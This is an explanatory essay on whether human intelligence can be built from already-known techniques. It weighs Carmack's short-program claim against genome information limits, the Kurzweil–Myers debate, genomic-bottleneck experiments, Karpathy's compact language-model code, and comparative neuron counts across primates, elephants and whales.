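# Is human intelligence a combination of known parts, and what does its slow evolution imply for AGI timelines?

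## What does it mean to say that intelligence is a combination of known parts?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable human. Researchers disagree about how much new science building one requires. Some programmers and researchers think the necessary machine learning techniques have already been published and only need to be combined in a modest amount of code. Others point out that biological evolution, the only process known to have produced human intelligence, took hundreds of millions of years after the first animals with nervous systems appeared. They doubt that engineers can do the same in a few decades.

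### Carmack's case

John Carmack is the best-known advocate of the first view. He co-founded id Software, led the programming of the video games Doom and Quake, and was later chief technology officer of the virtual-reality company Oculus. When he turned to AGI in 2019, he wanted to try a problem "where the solution really isn't in sight", according to a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog. Three years later he thought he could estimate roughly how large the solution would be.

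Carmack made the case in *John Carmack*, an August 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said the code for AGI was likely to be "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions of lines of code". One person could conceivably write that much, but not a new web browser or operating system. He bet that fewer than six key insights were missing, each short enough to fit on the back of an envelope, though nobody yet knew what they were. He still thought it likely, as he had predicted earlier, that people would look back and find clear antecedents of all the remaining steps in the existing literature. He had in mind clever work from the 1990s and before, which people forgot because it failed when they tried it on a dozen artificial neurons. The eventual recipe might combine a result from animal training, another from neuroscience, and a curriculum for the system to learn from.

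A few months later, in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, he supported the claim with figures. Google's Chrome browser has 20 to 30 million lines of code, while the core programs of GPT-3 (a language model), Imagen (an image generator) and AlphaFold (a predictor of protein structures) have thousands each. His main evidence was that the whole human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, and only a part of it concerns the brain. He was less sure how to reach AGI, which he said was "not a simple matter of engineering", and he put the chance of first signs of it by 2030 at about 60 per cent.

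### Three claims that travel together

Carmack's case contains three claims, and people who repeat it tend to run them together.

- The *combination claim*: human-level intelligence consists of primitives that are already known, suitably arranged. A primitive is a basic operation or technique that people already understand and can use as a part. Gradient descent (changing a system's numbers in small steps, each of which reduces its error) is one. So are attention, which lets a network weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others, and reward learning.
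- The *short-program claim*: the source code of an AGI, without anything the system learns, would be small.
- The *early-discovery claim*: people will find the right arrangement soon.

A solution can be a combination of known parts without being short or discoverable early, as a combination lock shows. Its parts are the ten digits, which everybody knows, but if the lock has a million dials, the solution is a million digits long. With forty dials, the solution fits on one line, but there are 10^40 candidates. A machine that tried a trillion of them every second would need about 3 × 10^20 years to get through the list, so early discovery is hopeless even though the solution is short.

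Suppose, however, that each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit. Forty dials then take at most 400 tries. The parts and the length are the same as before; the difference lies entirely in the feedback. A lot of the dispute about AGI is at bottom a dispute about clicks, that is, about whether a half-right design performs visibly better than a wrong one. (The lock is harsher than the real problem in one way, since it has a single solution and many different programs might count as AGI.)

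Intelligence could also be a short program without being a combination of known parts, because a short program can depend on an operation that nobody has thought of yet. Carmack's missing insights might be of that kind. If they are new, the combination claim is false, even if the code is as short as he expects. The claim could still be true if they turn out to be old ideas from forgotten papers. Early discovery doesn't require a short program either, since software companies routinely produce programs of tens of millions of lines.

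Whether the combination claim is informative also depends on the size of the parts. If the parts are small enough, the claim is true but uninformative, because every possible program is an arrangement of a few dozen kinds of machine instruction and every brain is an arrangement of familiar chemical elements. The claim has content only if the parts are as large as whole techniques. Even then, there are about 1.4 × 10^15 ways to pick six techniques from a list of a thousand, without counting the different ways to connect the six. Researchers narrow the search with theories and with partial results that show whether they are getting closer, so the count is a measure of how much narrowing those theories and results have to provide.

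### Is the list of parts complete?

People who know the existing techniques well give opposite answers. In April 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate about how far text models can go was over and that they would go all the way to AGI. His position is stronger than Carmack's because it leaves no half-dozen insights to be found, at least in the basic architecture.

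Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found modern reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), thinks almost the opposite. He left Keen Technologies, Carmack's AGI company, in July 2026 to start his own laboratory. He called current deep-learning methods weak and inefficient and said they needed "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking" (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He argues that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate its own output, and so cannot make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. He wants agents that keep learning from their surroundings for as long as they run.

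Each man has a company that depends on the answer, and neither statement proves his view. The statements do show that specialists, not just uninformed outsiders, disagree about whether intelligence is a combination of known parts.

Carmack's position seems to have changed. In the Dallas interview, he thought the tools of deep learning would "almost certainly" lead to AGI once somebody worked out how to combine supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. In his slides for a 2025 talk, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, he writes "There are key, fundamental discoveries to be made", and near the end he asks whether neural networks and backpropagation are the right approach. That question doesn't amount to a retraction, but the open problems on the other slides are basic. Networks find it much harder to learn several games one after another than to learn them side by side. With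 Gato, DeepMind's multi-task system, learning a new game from scratch worked better than starting from what the system had learned on other tasks. Nobody in the dispute has shown whether old ideas can fix these problems.

### Code and learned content

The short-program claim is less extravagant than it sounds because it leaves out most of what a working system contains, as a small neural network shows.

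Consider a network that reads handwritten digits. Each picture is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so the input x is a list of 784 numbers. A middle layer has 100 units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total on if it is positive and zero if it is not. Ten output units, one for each digit, do a similar sum, and a function called softmax turns their totals into probabilities:

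h = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

p = softmax(W₂h + b₂)

The weights W and constants b start out random (or at zero), and the network's first answers are guesses. Training consists of showing it a picture whose digit is known and computing the error L = −log p(right digit), which is large when the network gave the right answer a low probability. Backpropagation then works out, from the output layer backwards, how much a small change in each weight would alter that error. Gradient descent moves every weight w a little way in the direction that helps:

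w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is a small step size. Then comes the next picture, and so on through tens of thousands of them.

A programmer can write all this in twenty or thirty lines of Python. The primitives are the weighted sum, the cut-off at zero, softmax, backpropagation and gradient descent. The *learning algorithm* is the procedure a system uses to change itself in response to data or experience, here the loop that measures the error and adjusts the weights. The *learned content* is what the system acquires through that procedure, here 79,510 numbers (78,500 going into the middle layer and 1,010 going out of it). Nothing in the code describes the shape of a seven. The same program will produce a network that sorts clothes if it is given pictures of ten kinds of clothing instead.

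The learned content can also grow with almost no change to the program. Changing the size of the middle layer from 100 units to 10,000 means editing one number in the program, and the learned content rises a hundredfold, to 7,950,010 numbers. This is what Carmack meant when he described both the brain and the AI systems of his day as a simple program exploited at massive scale. In a brain, the learning algorithm is whatever rules change the connections between nerve cells with experience, and the learned content is the pattern and strength of the resulting connections. Wiring that an animal has before any experience counts as part of the program.

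How short the code looks depends on what is counted. Clark (2022) shared Carmack's remarks with a mailing list in *The code for AGI will be simple*. Another member, Telmo Menezes, replied that a few lines of modern Python rely on decades of other people's programming, and asked how many lines the Linux kernel had. Carmack acknowledges this dependence and says that his counts exclude the supporting frameworks.

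That supporting code matters less than it seems to, because most of it provides speed and convenience. The central operation of a neural network is multiplying two tables of numbers, which a beginner could write as three nested loops. Carmack told Fridman that such loops in plain Python can run thousands to perhaps a million times slower than the same operation on a graphics processor. The three loops are a fair measure of how much anyone has to discover, but building a working machine also takes the rest of the code and the chips it runs on.

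Data matter too. Carmack imagined that a thief who stole the secret of AGI on a thumb drive would still need the right data centre and the right "life experience curriculum" to make it worth anything. So even if the program is short, we still don't know how much hardware and experience it needs before it is intelligent.

### Evolution as evidence for both sides

Evolution enters the dispute twice, with opposite signs.

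People who expect AGI to be hard often point to how long human intelligence took to evolve. Natural selection tested enormous numbers of animals at once, in the real world and all over the planet, and still took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to human cognition. They argue that if such a large search took that long to produce human-level intelligence, and did so in only one lineage, then good designs must be rare or hard to reach, and a few thousand researchers should not expect to stumble on one.

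Some people expect human-level intelligence to be easier to engineer than it was to evolve. Mutations occur without regard to whether they will be useful, and selection keeps a change only if it helps immediately or at least does little harm. Evolution is therefore unlikely to reach a design that requires three useless steps before a useful fourth. Each trial takes a lifetime, and selection favors intelligence only where it leads to more offspring, in a body that has to find enough food to power its brain. Engineers can aim for intelligence directly, discard a bad design in an afternoon, copy a good one from a rival, and use as much electricity as they can pay for. Evolution produced human intelligence despite its limitations, so on this view the engineers' goal looks close.

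The two arguments share their facts and can both be right, since the forty-dial lock is impossible to open for someone who can't hear the clicks and quick for someone who can. The two sides disagree about whether the long wait reflects the difficulty of intelligence or only weak selection for it, and about whether the engineers' advantages outweigh the number of evolution's trials. Any inference from the history of life on Earth is also complicated by the fact that our one case is not a random sample, because only a planet where intelligence appeared has anyone on it to ask how long it took.

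### The brain in figures

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion nerve cells, or neurons. Researchers got this count by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counting samples of it. Goriely argued in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024) that the data do not justify so exact a number and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion. Lent, one of the neuroscientists behind the original count, defended it in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). The disagreement hardly matters for arguments about AGI, which do not depend on a factor of 1.5. About 16 billion of the neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*, and individuals differ by as much as a factor of two.

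Neurons pass signals to each other at junctions called synapses. The common figure for the human brain is roughly 100 trillion (10^14) synapses, as in the survey of brain research *From glowing neurons to newborn memories* (2025). This is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it works out to a little over a thousand synapses per neuron.

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a range of 15 to 25. At 20 watts, it uses about 400 kilocalories a day, roughly a fifth of what an adult eats. Sutton hopes to build an agent that runs on the same 20 watts and has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

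Carmack also compared synapses with parameters. He put GPT-3 at 160 billion parameters (OpenAI's figure is 175 billion) and concluded that computers were still short of the brain by about a factor of 500. He thought the real gap was smaller because brains are slow and sloppy and spend much of their capacity on things that don't matter for intelligence. The comparison assumes for convenience, without measurement, that one synapse does about as much work as one parameter.

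## How short could the program be?

Carmack's main evidence for a short program was the size of the human genome. A child's brain develops from inherited DNA, the egg and womb, and experience. The genome's size limits how much of the brain's design can come from DNA. That limit is easy to calculate, but people who agree on the number have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

### The genome and the wiring list

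Each position in DNA holds one of four chemical letters, and picking one letter out of four takes two bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion positions, which gives it a capacity of

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 megabytes

This is an upper limit, because the genome also has to provide for the liver, the bones and the everyday running of every cell, and long stretches of it have no known function. *Lost in translation* uses the same calculation to ask how far different people can share one brain architecture, and calls it implausible that every position in the genome matters to the brain. Biologists disagree widely about how much of the genome does anything. If a tenth of it did, and half of that tenth concerned the brain, the brain's inherited design would come to about 39 megabytes.

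Now suppose that somebody wanted to write down every connection in a brain. With 86 billion neurons, giving each one its own number takes a little over 36 bits. The list would go through the neurons in order and name the target of each connection:

10¹⁴ synapses × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 450 terabytes

That is about 580,000 times the capacity of the genome. A more compact list could ignore the order of the entries under each neuron, which doesn't matter, but it would still be about 450,000 times too long. Neither list records how strong any connection is. *Lost in translation* counts only one bit per synapse, and its total is still about 16,000 times the genome's capacity.

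Very small animals don't have this mismatch. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a complete table of which neuron connects to which has 302 × 302 entries, or about 90,000 bits. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate that the worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, so it could in principle store every connection individually. The human genome is only about thirty times as long as the worm's, but the human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons.

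So the human genome must contain rules for making connections instead of a list of them. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is just as short for a grid of a billion cells as for a grid of a hundred. Shuvaev and colleagues describe several kinds of rule that brains appear to use. Some cells carry molecular markers on their surface that guide growing nerve fibres to their destinations. Many brain regions repeat a single wiring module. In the visual cortex, simple rules that depend on the cells' activity can sort cells into columns that respond to edges at different angles.

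### Kurzweil against Myers

In August 2010, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the program's length from the genome's capacity. He started with about 800 million bytes and estimated that lossless compression, which removes repetition without discarding information, would reduce this to 50 million. He thought about half of that concerned the brain, and he equated those 25 million bytes with a million lines of code. According to a press report, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain.

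PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, quoted these figures and called the premise "utterly false" (Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*). He wrote that "The genome is not the program; it's the data." He argued that the genome holds a collection of molecular tools and the conditional logic that switches them on and off, and that the brain emerges from interactions among cells. Biologists understand very few of those interactions. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that helps to control cell growth. Biologists could not work out its function from its sequence, so they had to alter some proteins and measure the effect on others.

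Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He expected researchers to study the brain itself, within two decades, and was using the genome only to answer people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code. Myers (2010) responded in his second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, that nobody would count the transistors in an Intel processor and conclude that operating systems and computer games must be simple.

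The analogy doesn't refute Kurzweil's claim, which covered only the brain before it interacts with its surroundings. A processor's transistor count doesn't limit the software it runs, because programmers write the software separately and load it from outside. A brain's input from outside is experience, which his claim excluded.

A blog post from the same week, *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), sides more with Myers and rejects that restriction. On its account no such brain exists, because the visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself and the motor system needs practice against gravity. That is a good objection to anyone who treats the genome as a description of a finished brain. It does less damage to a claim about how much a designer has to supply, since ordinary light and gravity are available to every child, much as a training set is available to a programmer who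 didn't write it. (A later section takes up what growth adds to the inherited information.)

Myers has a stronger point in the example of RHEB. The length of a program depends on the language. Mathematicians measure the complexity of an object x by the length K(x) of the shortest program that produces it, and for any two general-purpose programming languages A and B

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

where c is the length of a translator that lets A run programs written in B. DNA is written for living cells. A computer that ran it would need, as its translator, a simulation of cell chemistry and a description of the fertilised egg. Nobody knows how long that would be, and Kurzweil's million lines leave it out. But c can't plausibly hide hundreds of terabytes about human wiring, because much the same cell chemistry operates in yeast, which has no neurons at all.

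Myers also pointed out that every pyramidal neuron, the most common type in the cortex, is unique, and that the genome doesn't specify how they differ. If he is right, the differences come from chance and experience. An engineer would then need a rule that produces suitable variety, rather than a copy of any particular pattern.

Kurzweil was therefore right that the genome rules out trillions of lines of inherited design, and Myers was right that it doesn't yield a million lines that anyone could sit down and write. The million-line figure is also shaky because it assumes a sixteenfold compression. That looks optimistic, since old repeats in DNA have diverged through mutation and a lossless method has to record every difference. Without compression, half the genome comes to about 15 million lines at Kurzweil's rate of 25 bytes a line, not far below the 20 to 30 million that Carmack gave for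 Chrome. Carmack's "tens of thousands of lines" would take up about a megabyte, under half a per cent of the genome. The genome's size is consistent with his estimate, but equally consistent with one several hundred times larger.

### Squeezing a skill through a small genome

Rules that repeat a module can produce a grid or a column, but it is less clear how they could produce a skill, such as a spider's ability to build a web soon after birth. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the examples of mice that react to looming shapes and newly hatched turtles that head for the sea. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued in 2019 that the genome must encode such abilities in far less information than the neural circuits themselves contain. He called this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Five years later, in the paper by Shuvaev, Lachi and others,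 he and three colleagues used artificial networks to test whether a skill can be encoded in so little information.

They used two networks. The large one, the p-network (p for phenotype, the organism that results from the genes), does the task. The small one, the g-network, represents the genome. Each unit in the p-network has a binary label, which represents the molecular tags on a neuron. The g-network takes the labels of two units and outputs one number, the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of units sets all the connection strengths in the p-network.

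Training goes round in a loop:

1. Train the p-network briefly on its task.
2. Train the g-network to reproduce the p-network's weights as closely as it can.
3. Discard the p-network's weights and let the g-network generate new ones.
4. Start again from the generated weights.

For handwritten digits the researchers went round 500 times. Their aim, as they write it, is to minimise

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

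where G is the artificial genome, E₀ is the error of the p-network before any training of its own, H is the size of the genome, and γ sets how much size counts against accuracy. In practice they fixed the size and reduced the error.

The p-network for digits was a larger version of the one in the previous section, with 800 units in the middle layer. A g-network of 1,973 numbers generated all but ten of its 636,010 parameters. Without any training after its weights were generated, the p-network classified 94 per cent of new digits correctly. With random weights, it would have got about 10 per cent right.

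| Task | Parameters in p-network | Compression | Correct before training | Ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten classes | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy on digits fell to chance, so the g-network had captured how the weights were arranged, not just their distribution. In BeamRider, a video game about shooting down enemy ships, a network with 3.3 million parameters kept nearly all of its trained skill at about 3,500-fold compression. For HalfCheetah, a simulated animal that has to run, the researchers report excellent first attempts at only 4.9-fold compression, with a modest decline beyond that. Cheetahs controlled by compressed networks ran normally, whereas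 many controlled by ordinary networks had learned to earn their reward by tumbling or sliding on their backs.

A brain would need a compression ratio more than 150 times higher than the largest of these. That gap may not matter much, because the smallest possible g-network grows only with the logarithm of the number of units, so larger networks could allow higher ratios. But nobody has shown that a useful network the size of a brain could be compressed this way.

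The search procedure also had help that evolution lacks. Both networks learned by gradient descent, and the p-network's trained weights shaped the next version of the genome, as if parents could write what they had learned into their DNA. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic. Their experiments show that compact genomes for these skills exist, but not how long natural selection would take to find one.

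The results on learning matter more for AGI. On the photographs, compressed networks started at a higher level but then improved no faster than ordinary ones did from the same level. On a new task, the benefit depended on what the genome had stored. A genome for digits made it slightly harder to learn to recognise clothes, as though the network first had to unlearn the digits. A genome for photographs helped with pictures of house numbers as much as copying all the trained weights did, with 92 times fewer numbers. The advantage came from the early layers, which respond to features that most pictures share. In these experiments, a small genome stored skills and useful starting points but didn't make the networks better at learning.

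*The Genomic Code* (2024), by Kevin Mitchell and Nick Cheney, goes further, claiming that the genome "instantiates a generative model of the organism". In machine learning, a generative model produces new examples of something, such as faces, from a compact internal description rather than from stored copies. The g-network is a small example, since it contains no list of the weights it produces.

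### A thousand lines about what to learn

If the genome doesn't encode the wiring, it could encode a good architecture, a good learning algorithm, or instructions about what to learn. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who runs Convergent Research, suspects that AI researchers have neglected the last of these.

He puts the idea in terms of loss functions, which are formulas that turn a system's performance into a single number for training to reduce. The error L = −log p(right digit) in the digit network is one. Language models mostly train on an equally simple formula, which penalises the model for giving a low probability to the word that comes next. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Marblestone described a "personal hunch" that evolution may have built many specialised loss functions into the brain, for different regions and different stages of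 childhood (Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*).

One difficulty with innate goals is that the genome can't refer to things a person hasn't learned about yet. Marblestone's answer comes from Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into a learning part, chiefly the cortex, and a steering part in older regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering part has crude senses of its own, and might produce a flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards the body. Another region, perhaps the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch a moment in advance, using anything the cortex has learned. Soon the word "spider" alone triggers the prediction. An inherited response to small, dark, moving things is then linked to a concept that depends on language.

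Such rules could be very short. Patel said that a reward function in Python is "literally a line", so a thousand of them would take up almost no space in the genome. The evidence is indirect and comes from surveys of cell types, especially in mice, which find many more unusual types in the steering regions than in the cortex. This fits the proposal because inherited wiring needs cells that can recognise each other by their surface molecules, while a cortex that learns can repeat a few types many times. But the steering regions also control hunger, body temperature and reflexes, and they might need varied cells for those jobs even if they played no part in the cortex's learning. Marblestone says that nobody knows how all these cells connect or what their circuits do, and he had no figure when Patel asked how many megabases of DNA the brain's instructions take up.

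His proposal would keep the program short but make it harder to write. Each of the thousand lines would record something that natural selection discovered about what a young animal should attend to, and most of these discoveries are not in any textbook. The program could therefore be short even if human intelligence is not a combination of known parts, because some of the parts may still be unknown.

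### The size of a working language model

Programmers have already written short learning programs that work. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has spent about ten years reducing language models to their essentials. His *microgpt* presents the result, a single 200-line file that trains and runs a small GPT-type model. His first version had 243 lines, according to *The Illustrated MicroGPT*, and he then found a simpler way to write the part that computes gradients. The code imports only modules that come with Python, so it uses no machine-learning library.

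The program reads names such as "emma" and "olivia" and learns to predict each letter from the ones before it. It has 4,192 parameters, of which 1,120 represent letters and positions, 1,024 are used for attention, and 2,048 process the result. At first it gives the right letter a probability of about 1 in 27, the same as random guessing. After training on 1,000 names, which takes roughly a minute on a laptop, the typical probability is about 1 in 11, and the program produces names like "kamon" and "vialan".

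Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) covers every step of making a small chatbot, from preparing the text to providing a web page for talking to the result. One version had 8,304 lines in 44 files, or about 334,000 characters. It relies on PyTorch, the standard deep-learning library, and another 2,004 lines list the outside packages it needs. PyTorch is far larger than nanochat, but Carmack leaves that kind of supporting code out of his counts. Willison reported that the basic run produces a model with about 561 million parameters from about 24 gigabytes of text. At two bytes per parameter, the weights are about 3,400 times the size of the code, and the text is about 72,000 times the size of the code.

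As with the digit network, a larger model needs hardly any more code. Karpathy trained a version with 1.9 billion parameters for about $800, and in a later release of *nanochat* the user sets the model's size with one number, its depth. If a program as long as nanochat trained a model with 100 billion parameters, the weights would be about 600,000 times the size of the code. That is close to the ratio between the wiring list and the genome. The match is a coincidence of the units, but the example shows that a small program can produce an enormous result outside biology too.

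How much this supports Carmack depends on what the short programs leave out. Karpathy writes in microgpt that "everything else is just efficiency", and in his guide that none of the changes between microgpt and a model like ChatGPT alters the core algorithm. But he lists many changes. Companies filter trillions of tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), mix the sources carefully, train further on selected conversations, and add reinforcement learning, which requires somebody or something to score the answers. They also tune settings, and wrong ones can waste millions of dollars. A setting takes up one line however many experiments it took to find, so a line count misses most of that knowledge.

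The basic nanochat model solves about 5 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, and 8 per cent after reinforcement learning. Karpathy compares talking to it with talking to a kindergartener. The best systems are far more capable, and if he is right about the core algorithm, the difference comes mostly from scale, data and tuning. A few thousand lines are therefore enough for a general method of learning from text, but Brockman and Sutton disagree about whether that method, or one about as compact, can reach AGI.

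### Counting the candidates

A short program can be very hard to find, like the setting of the forty-dial lock, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. Each extra bit doubles the number, and doubling the length squares it. A program of 1,000 bits would be only 125 characters long, short enough for a single text message, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, strings of that length, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

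Most of those strings are gibberish, so the count should be lower. At nanochat's average of 40 characters a line, 200 lines come to 8,000 characters. If Python's grammar and common sense left the programmer only one yes-or-no choice per character, there would still be 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸, possible programs as long as microgpt, and about 10¹⁰⁰⁵⁰⁰ as long as nanochat. Many different programs might work equally well, but dividing by even a trillion trillion of them would lower the exponent by only 24.

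People looking for a program start with knowledge that narrows the search. Karpathy knew what a GPT was before he began to shorten one, and Kurzweil planned to get his million lines by studying brains. This knowledge can be measured in bits, with one bit for each fact that rules out half of the remaining candidates. Finding the right 8,000-bit program therefore takes about 8,000 bits of guidance from theory, experiments, or how well earlier attempts scored. Evolution also started from what already worked, making small changes to genomes that built working animals rather than drawing from all 2^(6.2 billion) possible genomes. Many of those animals have had brains for the last several hundred million years.

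## Is the human brain built from parts that other animals have?

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six or seven million years ago, and animals have had nervous systems for roughly a hundred times as long. If a human brain is an ape's brain with more neurons, nearly everything that human intelligence requires evolved before there were any humans. But human intelligence may also depend on a mechanism that no other animal has, in which case it is a combination of known parts only if engineers know that mechanism too.

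### Counting neurons

Elephants and whales have larger brains than people do, so size alone can't explain human intelligence. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, suspected that brains of equal size could hold very different numbers of neurons. She and Lent developed the counting method behind the figure of 86 billion. Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, give the procedure:

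1. Cut the brain into blocks and grind each block in detergent, which breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei whole.
2. Add a dye that sticks to DNA, shake the liquid until it is even, and count the glowing nuclei in four tiny samples.
3. Multiply the average by the volume of liquid to get the number of cells.
4. Add an antibody that attaches only to the nuclei of neurons, and find what share of at least 500 nuclei carry it.

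If a block yields 100 millilitres of liquid with 10 million nuclei per millilitre, and a fifth of the nuclei carry the antibody, the block had a billion cells, 200 million of them neurons.

Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues have now counted more than 200 vertebrate species this way. When they plot brain mass M, in grams, against the number of neurons N, primates follow a different curve from other mammals:

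primates: M = e^(−21.061) × N^1.130

other mammals: M = e^(−23.795) × N^1.291

A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is about 13 times as large. In other mammals it is about 20 times as large, because the neurons become larger and more thinly spread as their number grows. A brain of 1,500 grams, about the human size, would have 80 billion neurons on the primate curve and 29 billion on the curve for other mammals. The human count of 86 billion is close to the primate figure, but this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because the human count is part of the data used to fit the curve. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* calls the human brain "not extraordinary within primates", except that it has the most neurons.

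The fit is looser for the cortex alone. A separate primate equation that Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues use predicts about 25 billion cortical neurons for a 1,500-gram brain, but the measured human average is 16 billion, so humans have no surplus of cortical neurons for their brain size.

| Animal | Brain (kg) | Cortical neurons, dissolved tissue | Cortical neurons, counted in slices |
|---|---|---|---|
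| Human | 1.5 | 16 billion | about 20 billion |
| Gorilla, orangutan | 0.4–0.5 | about 8 billion | |
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 | about 7.4 billion | |
| African elephant | 4.6 | 5.6 billion | |
| Minke whale | 2.7 | 3.2 billion | 12.8 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3.1–4.6 | none (predicted: about 3 billion) | 37.2 billion |

The chimpanzee figure is double the 3.7 billion neurons that Collins and colleagues (2016) counted in one hemisphere. An elephant's brain is three times as heavy as ours but has only about a third as many cortical neurons. It also has about 45 neurons in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, for every one in the cortex, so it has far more neurons in total than a human brain. The case for scaling therefore depends on counting only cortical neurons. That choice is defensible because planning and language depend heavily on the cortex, but it could be biased, since everyone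 who makes it already expects humans to rank first.

### The pilot whale

The long-finned pilot whale is the most awkward case for the idea that more cortical neurons make an animal more intelligent. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) took small samples from one hemisphere of each of ten brains and counted the neurons under a microscope. They multiplied the density by the volume of the cortex and got an average of 37.2 billion neurons, more than twice the human figure, which came from counts in dissolved tissue. They concluded that the number of cortical neurons does not explain why humans are cleverer than whales.

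Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues, who include Herculano-Houzel, think that counts of this kind are far too high. An earlier team had used slices to estimate that a minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons. Avelino‐de‐Souza's team dissolved half of a minke's brain and found a quarter as many. They attribute the difference to sparse sampling, because the earlier team had counted at most 215 neurons per brain, in about a dozen of more than 3,000 sections. The two methods agreed much better on the other cells, which are more numerous and therefore easier to sample. If pilot whales follow the same rule as cows, pigs and the minke, they have about 3 billion cortical neurons.

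This criticism is plausible but incomplete. Mortensen and colleagues counted about 200 neurons per animal, which gives a random error of only about 7 per cent, and all ten whales came out between 29 and 46 billion. Random error can't explain a twelvefold error in the same direction in all ten, so there would have to be a systematic fault in the sampling or in how people identified the neurons. The minke count comes from a single animal, and minkes are only distant relatives of pilot whales. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* attributes both features to the dolphin family, which includes pilot whales, relative to deep-diving toothed whales. A count from a dissolved pilot whale brain is needed to settle the question. If the high count is right, a large number of cortical neurons is not enough for human abilities, and the explanation must include how the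 neurons connect or what the animal can do with them.

### Could more capacity produce new abilities?

Even if we set whales aside, humans have only a little over twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. That seems like a small difference to explain why humans, but not chimpanzees, do algebra and build aeroplanes.

Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), propose that genetic changes increased information capacity throughout the human brain, and that abilities which look new result from this increase. They argue that a modest increase can be enough to produce such abilities. By information capacity they mean how much information per unit of time a brain can store and pass between systems such as memory, attention and learning.

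The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Uniquely Human Cognition* gives a simple example. To recognise the pattern ABAB, an animal has to remember four items. One that remembers only the last three can't tell ABAB from BBAB, however much it practises, because both end in BAB. Room for a fourth item is a small increase in memory, but it makes a whole class of patterns learnable.

The proposal also has a simple biological mechanism. The number of cortical neurons depends on how many progenitor cells the embryo has and how long those cells produce neurons. Human embryos produce cortical neurons for longer than those of other primates, and it is easier to imagine a mutation prolonging this existing process than one building grammar into the brain.

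Cantlon and Piantadosi expect animals to have some success at supposedly human skills but to fail as the amount of information rises. They cite a 2012 experiment by Dean and colleagues, who used a puzzle box in which each stage depended on the one before. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages from others, but only children aged three and four managed the third. This result is consistent with a limit on how much information the animals could handle, but Dean and colleagues attributed the children's success to teaching, imitation and sharing, which they saw only in the children. Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory is also hard to refute, because it predicts partial success for every species, unless someone first measures each animal's capacity and predicts where it will fail.

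If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, the step from ape to human resembles raising the number that sets the size of a nanochat model. Engineers know how to make a model larger, but they would still need something equivalent to the ape to start from.

### One cortex, many jobs

The cortex is easier to scale up if it repeats a single design. Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University, proposed in 1978 that it does. He had found that neurons in the cortex form narrow vertical columns, and he argued that every region carries out basically the same operation. He thought one region processes vision and another processes hearing because they receive different inputs. *Cortical uniformity* is the hypothesis that all regions of the cortex run roughly the same learning algorithm.

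Mriganka Sur and his colleagues at MIT tested a version of this idea in ferrets by sending signals from the eye to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. Ferrets are born while the nerve fibres from their eyes are still growing. The researchers removed some of the fibres' usual targets in newborn ferrets and cut off the normal input to the relay station for sound. Fibres from the eye grew into that relay station, which passed visual signals to the auditory cortex as the animals grew up.

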